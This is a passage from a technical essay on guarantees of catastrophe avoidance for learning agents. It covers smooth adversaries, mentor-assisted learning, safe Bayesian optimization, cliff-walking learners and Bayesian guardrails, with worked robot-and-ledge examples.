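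The other limit is the number of dimensions. If the baseline spreads the robot's position evenly over a metre of floor, a 2 cm skid around a target well inside it gives σ of about 0.05. With ten such measurements and independent noise, σ falls to 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023), in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, avoid this problem by bounding only the chance of landing close to any given flat boundary. For normal noise of 2 cm, the chance of stopping within 1 mm of such a boundary is at most 4%, in any number of dimensions. The same bound holds for a pit 2 mm across, because the pit lies within 1 mm of a flat boundary drawn through its middle, but in ten dimensions the true risk from the pit would be far lower.

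### Guessing a threshold

A simple game shows how much even a weak limit on the adversary can help a learner. A threshold is hidden somewhere on a line of length 1. In each round the adversary names a point, and the learner guesses which side of the threshold it is on and then hears the right answer. This is the robot's problem of locating the ledge, except that a wrong guess only lowers the learner's score by one.

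A free adversary can make the learner wrong half the time. Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake give a short proof. The adversary picks the midpoint, 0.5, and tosses a coin to decide which side the threshold is on. It then keeps picking the midpoint of the remaining half and tossing again. Every answer is a fresh coin toss, so no strategy can do better than 50%, but some threshold still fits all the answers.

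The strategy requires so much precision that, on a line a metre long, the steps between points are smaller than an atom by round 34. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, argue that no real adversary is this precise, and study what happens if random noise moves each point after the adversary has chosen it.

Against a σ-smooth adversary with a uniform baseline, the learner can track the gap that must contain the threshold and guess as if the threshold were at the gap's midpoint. Each mistake at least halves the gap. Once the gap is narrower than σ/T, where T is the number of rounds, each new point has at most a 1/T chance of landing in it, so the learner should expect at most one more mistake. This makes the expected total at most about log₂(T/σ) + 2. The next table compares this limit over 1,000 rounds, rounded to whole mistakes, with the cap on risk for the 10,000 routes.

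| σ | Most mistakes to expect in 1,000 rounds | Cap on risk if 0.01% of states are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 19 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 22 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 25 | 100% |
| 0 (free adversary) | 500 | 100% |

In the guessing game, the learner makes only a few extra mistakes even at a value of σ that gives no protection against catastrophe, because each mistake halves what it still has to learn. A robot that learns by falling off the ledge cannot try again, and σ-smooth inputs alone do not make catastrophe avoidable.

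The game gets harder if the adversary's answers need not fit any threshold. The natural yardstick is then the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best fixed threshold in hindsight. For points moved by uniform noise of width γ, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that some strategy keeps the expected excess below

2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ)))

Over 100,000 rounds, this is about 3,200 mistakes if the noise is a hundredth of the line's length, and about 3,800 if it is a trillionth. Their proof cuts the line into bins far narrower than the noise, so two points almost never land in the same bin, and the learner needs to consider only a finite list of thresholds. As with the slots, the adversary must choose each point before seeing the noise. Otherwise it could subtract the noise from the point it wanted and play the coin-tossing strategy as before.

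Haghtalab and colleagues extend this kind of result to rules far more complicated than thresholds. They show that for rules of VC dimension d (the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way), the excess against an adaptive σ-smooth adversary grows roughly as √(dT ln(1/σ)), and that no learner can do much better.

σ-smoothness is sufficient for learning but stricter than necessary. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, worked out exactly which restricted adversaries a learner can cope with. For thresholds, there must be some baseline under which intervals with a tiny baseline share can only ever have a tiny probability. The probability may shrink much more slowly than the share does, for example as its square root, and sets other than intervals don't matter. Two thresholds disagree only about the points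 in the interval between them, so the adversary needs to concentrate its points there.

Making the adversary choose at random in half the rounds, on average, isn't enough to meet their criterion. The adversary is free in the other rounds, so it can still give a 50% probability to an arbitrarily small interval. By tossing coins in those rounds, it can make the learner wrong at least a quarter of the time overall. Testing a system on random cases half the time therefore doesn't protect it against an opponent who chooses the rest.

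Blanchard and Kpotufe also show that the learner doesn't need to know the restriction in advance. When the answers fit some threshold, the midpoint rule works against every adversary that some learner can handle. The same is true of its counterpart for flat boundaries in more dimensions, which gives each new point the label of the nearest region whose label is already certain.

Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake apply these ideas to robots whose motion changes abruptly, for example when a hand touches an object. A robot that keeps crossing the boundary between two kinds of motion can cause large prediction errors indefinitely. With random noise in the controls and the motion, their algorithm's average excess error per step tends to zero. The noise keeps the robot from lingering so close to the boundary that the algorithm can't tell which side the robot is on, though the robot may still cross the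 boundary at nearly every step.

### Noise as a defence

Designers can also add noise to defend a system. An image classifier's mistakes are a little like the slots in the floor. Brau and colleagues point out that the small changes that fool a classifier take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. An attacker who knows the classifier can go straight to the nearest error. In randomized smoothing, the defence that Cohen and colleagues analysed, the classifier votes on many noisy copies of the image. A thin sliver of errors near the image affects only a few of those votes.

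Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where changing one pixel by its full range is a change of 1, and 1% of the noisy copies get a wrong label. That 1% is −2.33 on the probit scale. If an attacker changes the image by 0.5, or one standard deviation, then by the shift formula the share of wrong labels can rise to at most Φ(−2.33 + 1), or 9.2%, so the right label still wins the vote easily. The wrong labels can't reach 50% until the change is at least 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16. If 40% of the copies already had the wrong label, a change of 0.13 could be enough to reach 50%.

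The vote makes this a strong defence. When 9.2% of the labels are wrong, the vote is still almost certain to give the right answer, whereas a robot with a 9.2% risk of falling will fall in about one run in eleven. The guarantee covers only changes up to the calculated size, and it ensures a stable label, which Brau and colleagues distinguish from a correct one. A smoothed classifier that is confidently wrong about an image will also be wrong about every image near it. The defender can make a mistaken certificate less likely only by testing more noisy copies, which takes more computation.

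The attacker may know the classifier, the noise width and the procedure, but not the particular noise, because the defender draws it after the image arrives. Suppose instead that the defender saves time by reusing a fixed list of 1,000 noise patterns, and the attacker obtains the list. The vote is now an average over 1,000 known points, like the stopping points of the robot with the toothed brake, and it jumps whenever one of them crosses into an error. The attacker can search for a single small change to the image that pushes more than half of the points into errors. Such a change may be hard to find, but the shift formula no longer rules it out.

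## What do catastrophe guarantees gain from smoothness, and what does steepness cost them?

A robot can't learn where a ledge is by falling off it, so it needs another source of information. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proposed a model in which a learning agent can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows it what to do in its current state. They proved that the agent can become safe and self-sufficient if the risk isn't too steep and the mentor's behaviour isn't too complicated.

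### A product of chances

In each of T rounds, the agent sees its state x and either chooses an action a or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, for the same sequence of states. If the mentor would survive with 99% probability and the agent with 95%, the regret is 4 percentage points. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

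Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average regret per round approaches zero, which is too weak here. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is wrong 1% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 5% risk of a fall, it has a 99.4% chance of falling at some point.

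### Borrowing an answer from a nearby state

An agent that asks less and less often must act in states where it has never seen the mentor act. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can borrow the mentor's answer from a similar state at a limited cost. They call this local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in state x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two states. Both payoffs on the left are for state x, and their difference is what the agent loses by doing what the mentor would do in x′.

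Local generalization follows from a Lipschitz risk if the mentor always picks the safest action. Suppose that the risk of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that x and x′ are a distance r apart. Then

μ(x, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, π(x′)) − Lr ≥ μ(x′, π(x)) − Lr ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − 2Lr

The first step moves from x to x′ with the borrowed action. The second holds because the mentor's choice in x′ is at least as safe there as any other action. The third moves back to x. The borrowed action is therefore at most 2Lr less safe in x than the mentor's choice there, so local generalization holds with a constant of 2L.

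The factor of two is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a robot on a 20 cm strip of floor, with a ledge at each end, must roll 10 cm forward or back, with a skid of 2 cm. The mentor sends it forward from the first half of the strip and back from the second half. From 11 cm, rolling back has a risk of 31% and rolling forward a risk of 69%. If the robot at 11 cm copies the mentor's answer from just short of the midpoint, it will roll forward, which adds 38 percentage points to its risk. With L at 0.2 per centimetre, the limit of 2L allows 40 points over that distance. The limit has to include both slopes because rolling forward becomes more dangerous as rolling back becomes safer. With perfect brakes, a copied answer could raise the risk from 0 to 100% over any distance, so no value of L would be large enough.

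But a sharp cliff doesn't always break the assumption. If the strip is 100 cm long and the robot has perfect brakes, rolling forward is fatal only from 90 cm onward, while the mentor stops recommending it at 50 cm. A fatal answer has to come from at least 40 cm away, so an L of 1/40 per centimetre is enough. In general, if the mentor stops recommending each action a distance m before it becomes fatal, L is at most 1/m, even without noise. Noise is needed only where there is no room for that margin, as on the short strip.

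### Asking in unfamiliar states

The agent's algorithm has two parts. One is a default learner that predicts what the mentor would do. It starts with a list of policies the mentor might be following and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent gets these answers by asking the mentor in about k randomly chosen rounds.

The second part checks whether a guess is safe to act on. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the action that the default learner suggests. If that state is within ε of the current one, the agent follows the guess. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

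In their follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues bound the regret by multiplying the number of wrong guesses by the most that each can cost. A wrong guess costs at most Lε, because the mentor took the same action in a state no further away than ε. The expected number of wrong guesses is of order (T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ), so it falls as the agent asks more random questions. They set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), which gives a total regret of order

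L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

T is the number of rounds and n is the number of measurements that make up a state. The VC dimension d measures how complicated the mentor's possible policies are, and σ limits how precisely an adversary can choose the states. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a fixed factor. The regret here is the sum of the differences in risk over all the rounds. If the mentor is perfectly safe, this sum is an upper limit on the agent's overall chance of catastrophe. (For the logarithm of the product, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest payoff that any action can have.)

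The bound shrinks because ε falls faster than the number of wrong guesses grows. The next table gives the distances for a state space one unit across. The last column gives k/T, the share of rounds with a random question, which equals the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the bound.

| Measurements n | Rounds T | Familiarity distance ε | Share of random questions, and factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
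| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 million | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.43 | 66% |
| 10 | 100 million | 0.19 | 43% |

With ten measurements, the agent still asks in almost half of 100 million rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n the number of questions grows only slightly more slowly than T. In their first paper, regret for n = 1 shrinks faster, as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/4), but the number of questions also grows faster, as T^(5/6) instead of T^(3/4).

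The follow-up also covers agents that must earn rewards as well as survive, and proves that an algorithm with the guarantee above earns almost as much per round as the mentor, even if some errors are irreversible. This result needs a stricter form of local generalization, in which a borrowed answer must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. On the 100 cm strip, the mentor's answers on either side of the midpoint send the robot to places 20 cm apart. Both places are safe, but the distributions hardly overlap, so no L satisfies the stricter assumption.

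### The price of a narrower noise width

For normal noise, L is about 0.4/s, or 0.8/s after the doubling for local generalization. Halving s therefore doubles the bound. To restore the original bound, T^(1/(2n+2)) must double, so the number of rounds T must grow by a factor of 2^(2n+2), ignoring logarithms.

| Measurements n | Extra rounds if s is halved | Extra rounds if s falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
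| 1 | 16 times as many | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 10 | about 4 million times | 10²² times |

Asking more questions is often much cheaper. The number of wrong guesses is inversely proportional to k, so an agent that asks twice as many random questions can offset a halved s without any extra rounds. With one measurement and 10,000 rounds, it would ask 2,000 random questions instead of 1,000. With ten measurements it can't double them, because it already asks in 66% of the rounds. (A weaker bound need not mean a more dangerous agent, which sets k and ε without knowing L.)

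The bound is also very pessimistic when the mentor is very safe. If the risk of every action comes from normally distributed noise, the shift formula gives a tighter limit. By the same three steps as before, an answer borrowed from a distance ε raises the risk by at most 2ε/s on the probit scale. The next table compares the two limits in a state where the mentor's own risk is one in a million.

| Distance ε to the borrowed answer | Risk at most, from the slope limit | Risk at most, from the shift formula |
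|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 8% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5s | 40% | 0.009% |
| s | 80% | 0.3% |
| 2s | 100% | 23% |

A safe mentor's answers therefore remain useful up to a distance of roughly s. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Many shallow dips

A gentle slope alone doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. In their first paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help on a share of steps approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the states are uniformly random and the agent knows L and the whole sequence of states in advance.

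The proof uses many small, hidden dips in safety. For example, with L = 1, a line of length 1 can be divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's ends, but its risk rises to 0.005% in the middle. The risk never changes at a rate greater than L, and the mentor, who knows the coin tosses, never has an accident.

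Suppose an agent spends a million rounds on this line and asks 1,000 questions. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

There must be far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent wrong in every round would have a better than 60% chance of survival. The number of sections in the proof grows with T, so the mentor's policy has more and more switches and its VC dimension has no limit. The positive result avoids this by keeping d fixed.

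A robot that skids substantially could hardly face such a floor. On a line one metre long, each section would be 0.1 mm wide, so a 2 cm skid would blur hundreds of sections together, just as it evened out the risk from the slots. A limit on the slope allows arbitrarily fine ripples if they are shallow enough, but normally distributed noise flattens fine ripples almost completely. An agent that could rely on the full smoothness of normal noise, and not only on a slope limit, might therefore avoid this trap.

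### Randomness in the wrong place

The other negative result drops local generalization but keeps everything else favourable. The states are independent and uniformly random, so they are σ-smooth with σ = 1, the most random case. The mentor follows a very simple policy, taking one action inside a single interval and the other everywhere else. But any action that differs from the mentor's is fatal.

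Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and the interval is one section chosen at random. The agent has at most a 10% chance of finding the interval by asking. If it doesn't find it and uses the outside action everywhere, about 100 of the million states will fall inside the interval, and the first of them will be fatal. If it instead tries the inside action in a section it hasn't asked about, that section is almost certainly the wrong one. Either way, its overall chance of catastrophe is about 90%. Plaut and colleagues prove that this chance approaches 100% as T grows, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approaches zero.

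Randomness in the states doesn't help here because the agent sees each state before it acts, so averaging over other possible states doesn't change the risk of its action in that one. In the bound, σ and s limit different things. A larger σ reduces the number of wrong guesses, which isn't enough when a single one is fatal, whereas noise between the action and the outcome reduces the harm from each wrong guess.

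Random states aren't always necessary, either. Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm for states on a line, where the mentor's action changes at only a few points. It divides the line into short buckets, asks one question in each, and splits any bucket that it uses often. If the mentor's policy has K segments and the buckets start with a length of T^(−c), the regret is at most

2LK × T^(1−2c)

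for any c between ½ and 1, even against an adversary who chooses every state exactly. With L = 1, two segments, c = ¾ and a million rounds, the regret is at most 0.4%, and the agent asks in at most about 16% of the rounds.

The adversary can still pick points closer and closer to a threshold, as in the guessing game, but a wrong guess there does almost no harm because the two actions are almost equally safe. Greater steepness also requires fewer extra rounds in this case. With c = ¾, restoring the bound after halving s takes only four times as many rounds.

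### A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot

Some risks do seem to change abruptly. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot are likely to carry similar risks of cancer if their density, location and so on are alike. They accept that local generalization may fail if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm and the agent's description treats size as a single dimension. They reply that the two spots would be dissimilar under a more nuanced description. The agent doesn't need this description explicitly, because it only has to compute the distance to the nearest stored example.

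This reply moves the steepness out of the risk and into the measure of distance. To keep L at 0.2 per unit when the risk jumps from 0 to 100%, the description must place the two sides of the jump at least five units apart. Its designer would have to know that the jump is at 3 mm, but when a robot has a poor map, that position is unknown.

The reply works better if the agent can measure something else that changes along with the risk, such as the tissue around the spot. But this adds a dimension, and with two measurements instead of one, halving s takes 64 times as many rounds rather than 16. Plaut and colleagues also concede that computing distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

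A more cautious mentor would be a simpler solution. If treatment is always safe and the doctor treats every spot larger than 2 mm, the agent can't copy a fatal answer from a spot that differs in size by less than 1 mm, so L is at most 1 per millimetre despite the jump. Some of the treatments would be unnecessary, but they don't count in a model that includes only catastrophes.

### Certifying the next step

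Without a mentor, an agent can still explore if it can measure how safe its present state is. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that explores this way, and tested it on movie recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Like the rover in Turchetta and colleagues' work, SafeOpt tries a new point only if the lowest plausible safety at a tested point, minus L times the distance between the two points, still meets the threshold.

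The probit scale makes a bigger difference to this rule when the catastrophe probabilities are smaller. When the robot's operators started from 1% and tolerated 5%, it allowed a step about seven times as long as the slope limit did. If they start from 0.1% and tolerate 1%, the slope limit allows a step of 0.023s and the probit scale allows one of 0.76s, which is 34 times as long. For a skid of 2 cm, those steps are less than half a millimetre and 1.5 cm. The operators can use the probit scale in the same rule if they measure safety as −Φ⁻¹(p) and set L to 1/s. Both steps are proportional to s, so better brakes, which shorten the skid, also shorten the step that each certificate allows.

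Such a certificate depends on the numbers used to compute it. SafeOpt computes the lowest plausible safety by subtracting a multiple of the estimated standard error, and the multiple prescribed by the theory is often too cautious to be practical. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that, as far as they could tell, every existing implementation had replaced the prescribed multiple with a rule of thumb, such as always using 2, which voids the guarantee.

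They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with a multiple of 2, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe point. A more recent formula with a valid proof led to no unsafe runs. But the formula needs an upper limit on the function's "RKHS norm", a measure of its overall roughness, and they say nobody knows how to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they set it too low, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the guarantee was supposed to limit unsafe runs to 1%. In all these runs L was slightly higher than the true maximum slope, so the failures came from the allowance for error, not L.

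Their own algorithm, LoSBO, uses L and a limit E on the measurement error to certify points as safe. It certifies a new point if the reading at the old one, minus E and minus L times the distance between them, is above the threshold. The true safety at the old point is at most E below the reading, and it can't fall faster than L on the way to the new one, so every certified point is definitely safe. This certainty requires measurement errors to have a maximum size, which normally distributed errors don't.

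LoSBO still needs a value for L, and an agent can't safely find one by trial because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, estimating L requires readings at points that must already be safe. In a summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations. A 2026 review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still describes finding an upper limit on L as "not trivial".

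Setting L very high to be safe can hinder the search. In one test in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), an overestimate kept the certified region from reaching the boundary of what was allowed, and the search stalled. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, describe the same dilemma for the RKHS norm, where too low a value can lead to unsafe experiments and too high a value can end exploration early. They estimate the norm by generating random functions that fit the readings so far and assuming that the true function's norm is typical of the norms of these functions.

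L matters even when an algorithm has plenty of data. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, again assume a known L, for a rover that estimates the safety of a place by averaging the readings within a radius λ. In tests that included real Martian terrain data, their method found nearly three times as many safe places as an older one, without any violations. Its error allowance includes a term Lλ, because a place λ away may differ in safety by that much. More readings reduce the random error but not this term. If L doubles, the rover has to halve λ to keep the term the same, so each reading applies to a smaller area.

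One recent method needs no slope limit. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, generate many random functions that agree with the readings and take the lowest value at each point as the lowest plausible safety. The functions may contain jumps. The guarantee holds if the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones, so the engineer replaces a limit on the slope with a belief about where jumps might be and how large they are. Using a model without jumps, the method tuned the controls of a real pendulum over 20 trials, none of which was unsafe. For a function with jumps, they showed only that the calculated range contained the function in a simulation. An engineer whose random functions never jump near the ledge would get no warning of it from this method either.

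## Does an agent become less safe as its model sharpens?

A robot that surveys a ledge before approaching it ought to be safer than one that doesn't. But slope-based guarantees weaken during the survey, because each reading of the ledge's position shrinks s and so increases L. A robot with perfect brakes and an almost perfect map has a very large L, and therefore almost no guarantee.

### One slope limit for the whole run

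Plaut and colleagues let the chance of catastrophe differ from step to step, but their local generalization assumption uses the same L at every step. If the risk is smooth only because the agent doesn't know where the edge is, L must be large enough for the sharpest belief the agent ever reaches, not just the wide belief it starts with, because its later actions depend on what it has learned.

Suppose the robot takes one independent reading of the ledge's position in each round. Over T rounds, s shrinks as 1/√T, so L grows as √T. With one measurement per state, the regret bound multiplies L by a factor that shrinks only as T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. The whole bound therefore grows as T^(1/4), or tenfold over 10,000 rounds. The bound for the separate algorithm for states on a line can still shrink if the agent asks more questions. With c = 0.9, it shrinks as T^(−0.3) even as L grows as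 √T.

To find out whether the agent is really in more danger, we have to look at what learning does to the risk itself.

### The risk at a fixed target

The robot with perfect brakes, a best estimate of 100 cm for the ledge and an s of 2 cm has a 2.3% risk at 96 cm. An exact survey would change that risk to either 0% or 100%. The robot should give the 100% result a probability of 2.3%, so its expected risk after the survey is still 2.3%.

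This is true of any survey, as long as the robot is calibrated (events it considers 2.3% likely happen 2.3% of the time) and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it could predict that a survey would on average raise its estimate of the risk, it should have raised the estimate already. For example, a survey with an error of 2 cm reduces s to 1.4 cm. The new risk at 96 cm is 0.23% or less in half the cases and higher than before in about one case in five, but the average remains 2.3%.

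The slope at a fixed target also stays the same on average, because it equals the density of the belief there, and the possible later densities average out to the present one. L grows only because it measures the peak of the density. Whether the robot is in more danger depends on how close to that peak it chooses to go.

### How close should the agent go?

Suppose an agent gains b for every metre it moves toward the cliff and loses C if it falls. It stays on the safe side of its best estimate, at a margin m. Moving slightly closer is worthwhile as long as the extra gain exceeds C times the extra risk, so the agent should stop where the slope of the risk equals b/C. With a normal belief, the slope is φ(m/s)/s, and solving for m gives

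m = s√(2 ln(C/(b s√(2π))))

The next table uses b = 1 and C = 1,000.

| Believed s | Steepest slope L | Best margin m | Risk at that margin | Risk there if the true s is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.4 per metre | 3.5 m | 0.027% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 m | 4 per metre | 0.41 m | 0.0023% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 m | 40 per metre | 0.046 m | 0.0002% | 1.1% |

From the first row to the last, L rises a hundredfold, while the risk the agent accepts falls by a factor of about 130. The slope at its chosen spot is 0.1 percentage points per metre in every row. The agent also gets more than 3 metres closer to what it wants. If its beliefs are accurate, a sharper model makes it both safer and more productive, even though L grows.

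Accurate knowledge can still lead to more accidents if it makes a dangerous job worth attempting. Suppose the robot's only useful target is 96 cm, and its operators won't run it at a risk above 1%. The current estimate is 2.3%, so they leave it switched off and it can't fall. If they pay for the survey with the 2 cm error, the new estimate will be 1% or less in 69% of cases, and in those cases they will run the robot. The overall chance of a fall then rises from zero to 0.13%, a risk they may well be right to accept.

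The best margin can grow as s shrinks. In the formula, it rises from zero at s = 0 to a peak at s = 0.24 × C/b, then falls back to zero at s = 0.4 × C/b. With b = 1 and C = 10, the peak comes at s = 2.4 m, where the margin is exactly one standard deviation. At s = 4 m, the agent knows so little about the ledge that a step back would hardly reduce its risk, so it does best to stand at its estimate of the edge.

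Economists have found the same pattern. *Discontinuous Payoff Functions under Incomplete Information* (Gill and Rose, 1994) shows that when the location of a jump in payoff is only partly known, the best choice near the jump is a U-shaped function of the amount of risk. Its applications include monopoly pricing, where a slightly higher price can lose the whole sale. The robot's best target likewise moves back from the estimated edge as s grows, and then forward again.

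Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, studied a manager who decides how much pollution to allow into an ecosystem such as a lake. Above a threshold, the lake recycles extra phosphorus, but this change is reversible. They found that precaution first rises and then falls as uncertainty grows, whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the lake or from the manager's ignorance of the threshold. A manager who is certain of being just below the threshold gains nothing by cutting pollution, and one who has no idea where it is would spend a lot on cuts that barely reduce the risk. Earlier economists had argued that more uncertainty about a reversible threshold always calls for more caution. In the published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, Brozovic and Schlenker (2011) suggest that this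 pattern helps explain why regulators make conflicting arguments about cutting pollution under uncertainty.

The size of the margin is therefore a poor guide to safety. In the robot's formula, the chosen risk always rises with s, even where the margin also grows, because the margin contains fewer standard deviations.

### Walking along the edge

In a well-known computer experiment, a learner finds its margin by trial and error. The experiment appears in *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward). An agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. One move in ten is random, so that the agent keeps exploring.

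The textbook compares two learning rules. Q-learning rates each move as if the agent will make the best possible moves from then on, while Sarsa rates it by what the agent actually does next, including random moves. The Q-learning agent learns the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and a random move occasionally sends it over the edge. The Sarsa agent learns a longer path farther from the edge and scores better during training.

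In the usual layout, the shortest path passes ten cliff squares. A quarter of the random moves go downward, so the chance of falling is 2.5% per square and about 22% per crossing. The agent loses about 22 points per crossing on average from falls, whereas walking one row higher adds only 2 steps. If fewer than about one move in a hundred is random, the edge is the better route. Sutton and Barto note that both agents would eventually settle on the edge path if the random moves were gradually phased out.

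The Sarsa agent's return to the edge is reasonable because its noise has shrunk. The Q-learning agent walks there from the start because it rates actions as if the noise were already gone. Neither way of learning is safe when a fall would be catastrophic, since both agents learn about the cliff by falling off it.

### When the model is sharp and wrong

The last column of the margin table shows what happens if an agent underestimates s by half. At a believed s of 0.1 m, its true risk is 2.1%, about 900 times its estimate. At 0.01 m the true risk is about 5,000 times the estimate. The true risk still falls from row to row, but much more slowly than the agent thinks.

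Overestimating s does far less harm than underestimating it. If s is 0.2 m and the agent believes it is 0.1 m, it stops 37 cm too close, which gains it 0.37 but adds about 21 to its expected loss. If s is 0.1 m and the agent believes it is 0.2 m, it stops 37 cm too far back, which leaves it about 0.35 worse off overall. The first error is nearly 60 times as bad. An agent that isn't sure which value is right should therefore lean toward the larger one. At even odds, its best margin is 74 cm, close to the 78 cm it would keep if it were sure that s was 0.2 m. Even a 1% chance of the larger value raises the best margin from 41 to 49 cm.

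So far, the error in s has shrunk in proportion to s. A fixed error in the map is worse, because more data can make the agent more confident in the wrong map. Suppose the robot's distance sensor places the ledge 3 cm too far away, and the robot's model doesn't allow for this. Each reading also has a random error of 2 cm. The robot averages its readings and applies the margin formula, again with b = 1 per metre and C = 1,000.

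| Readings | Believed s | Margin kept | Risk the robot calculates | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | 8.9 cm | 4 in a million | 0.16% |
| 4 | 1 cm | 4.6 cm | 2 in a million | 5.4% |
| 9 | 0.67 cm | 3.1 cm | 1.4 in a million | 42% |
| 25 | 0.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 0.8 in a million | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.2 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.4 in a million | almost 100% |

This robot does become less safe as its model sharpens. With one reading, it was uncertain enough to keep a margin that also covered the sensor's fault. More readings removed that protection without correcting the fault, even as the robot's calculated risk fell.

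The operators can fix this by including the fault in the model. If they allow for a calibration error with a standard deviation of 3 cm, s can't fall below 3 cm however many readings the robot takes, and the margin stays at about 13 cm or more. To do this, they have to think of the fault beforehand or compare the sensor with another instrument.

### Guarantees that improve with knowledge

Some safety guarantees don't rely on a slope limit, and these strengthen as the agent learns. They start from a list of possible worlds, which the agent weighs by Bayes' rule.

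Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that keeps just enough of its most likely world-models to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. The robot with a normally distributed belief about the ledge would plan as if the ledge were about two standard deviations nearer than its best estimate. The agent hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

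They proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The main step is to show that the predictions of all the models the agent still takes seriously converge to those of the true model in total variation distance. That distance limits how much the models can disagree about any event, however abrupt its boundary, so the steepness of the risk doesn't matter. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that hasn't happened before. This holds for any event in a class of limited complexity that the designers chose in advance, so they don't have to specify which events they are worried about.

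*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) uses a similar idea in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if it is too dangerous under any plausible theory of the world. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. Under Bayes' rule, if the true theory starts with probability P, the chance that its probability ever falls below δP is at most δ. So if α is set just below δP, the true theory stays plausible for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

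Suppose the ledge is at one of 1,000 equally likely positions, 1 mm apart, and the operators want a 99% guarantee. They need an α just under 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If the robot's readings have a random error of 1 cm, the nearest plausible ledge is about 41 mm closer to the robot than the best estimate after one reading, and about 5 mm closer after 100. A robot with perfect brakes that always stops short of the nearest plausible ledge has at least a 99% chance of never falling, and it gets closer to the edge as it learns. The cutoff is at a nearly fixed height on the belief's density curve, which is also where the margin formula places the stopping point.

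This guarantee can be very restrictive. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if it pays out more than a certain amount. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near one, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With α between these extremes, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the risk over all theories. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely settings of the machine, so even a 95% guarantee would have required an α below 0.00005.

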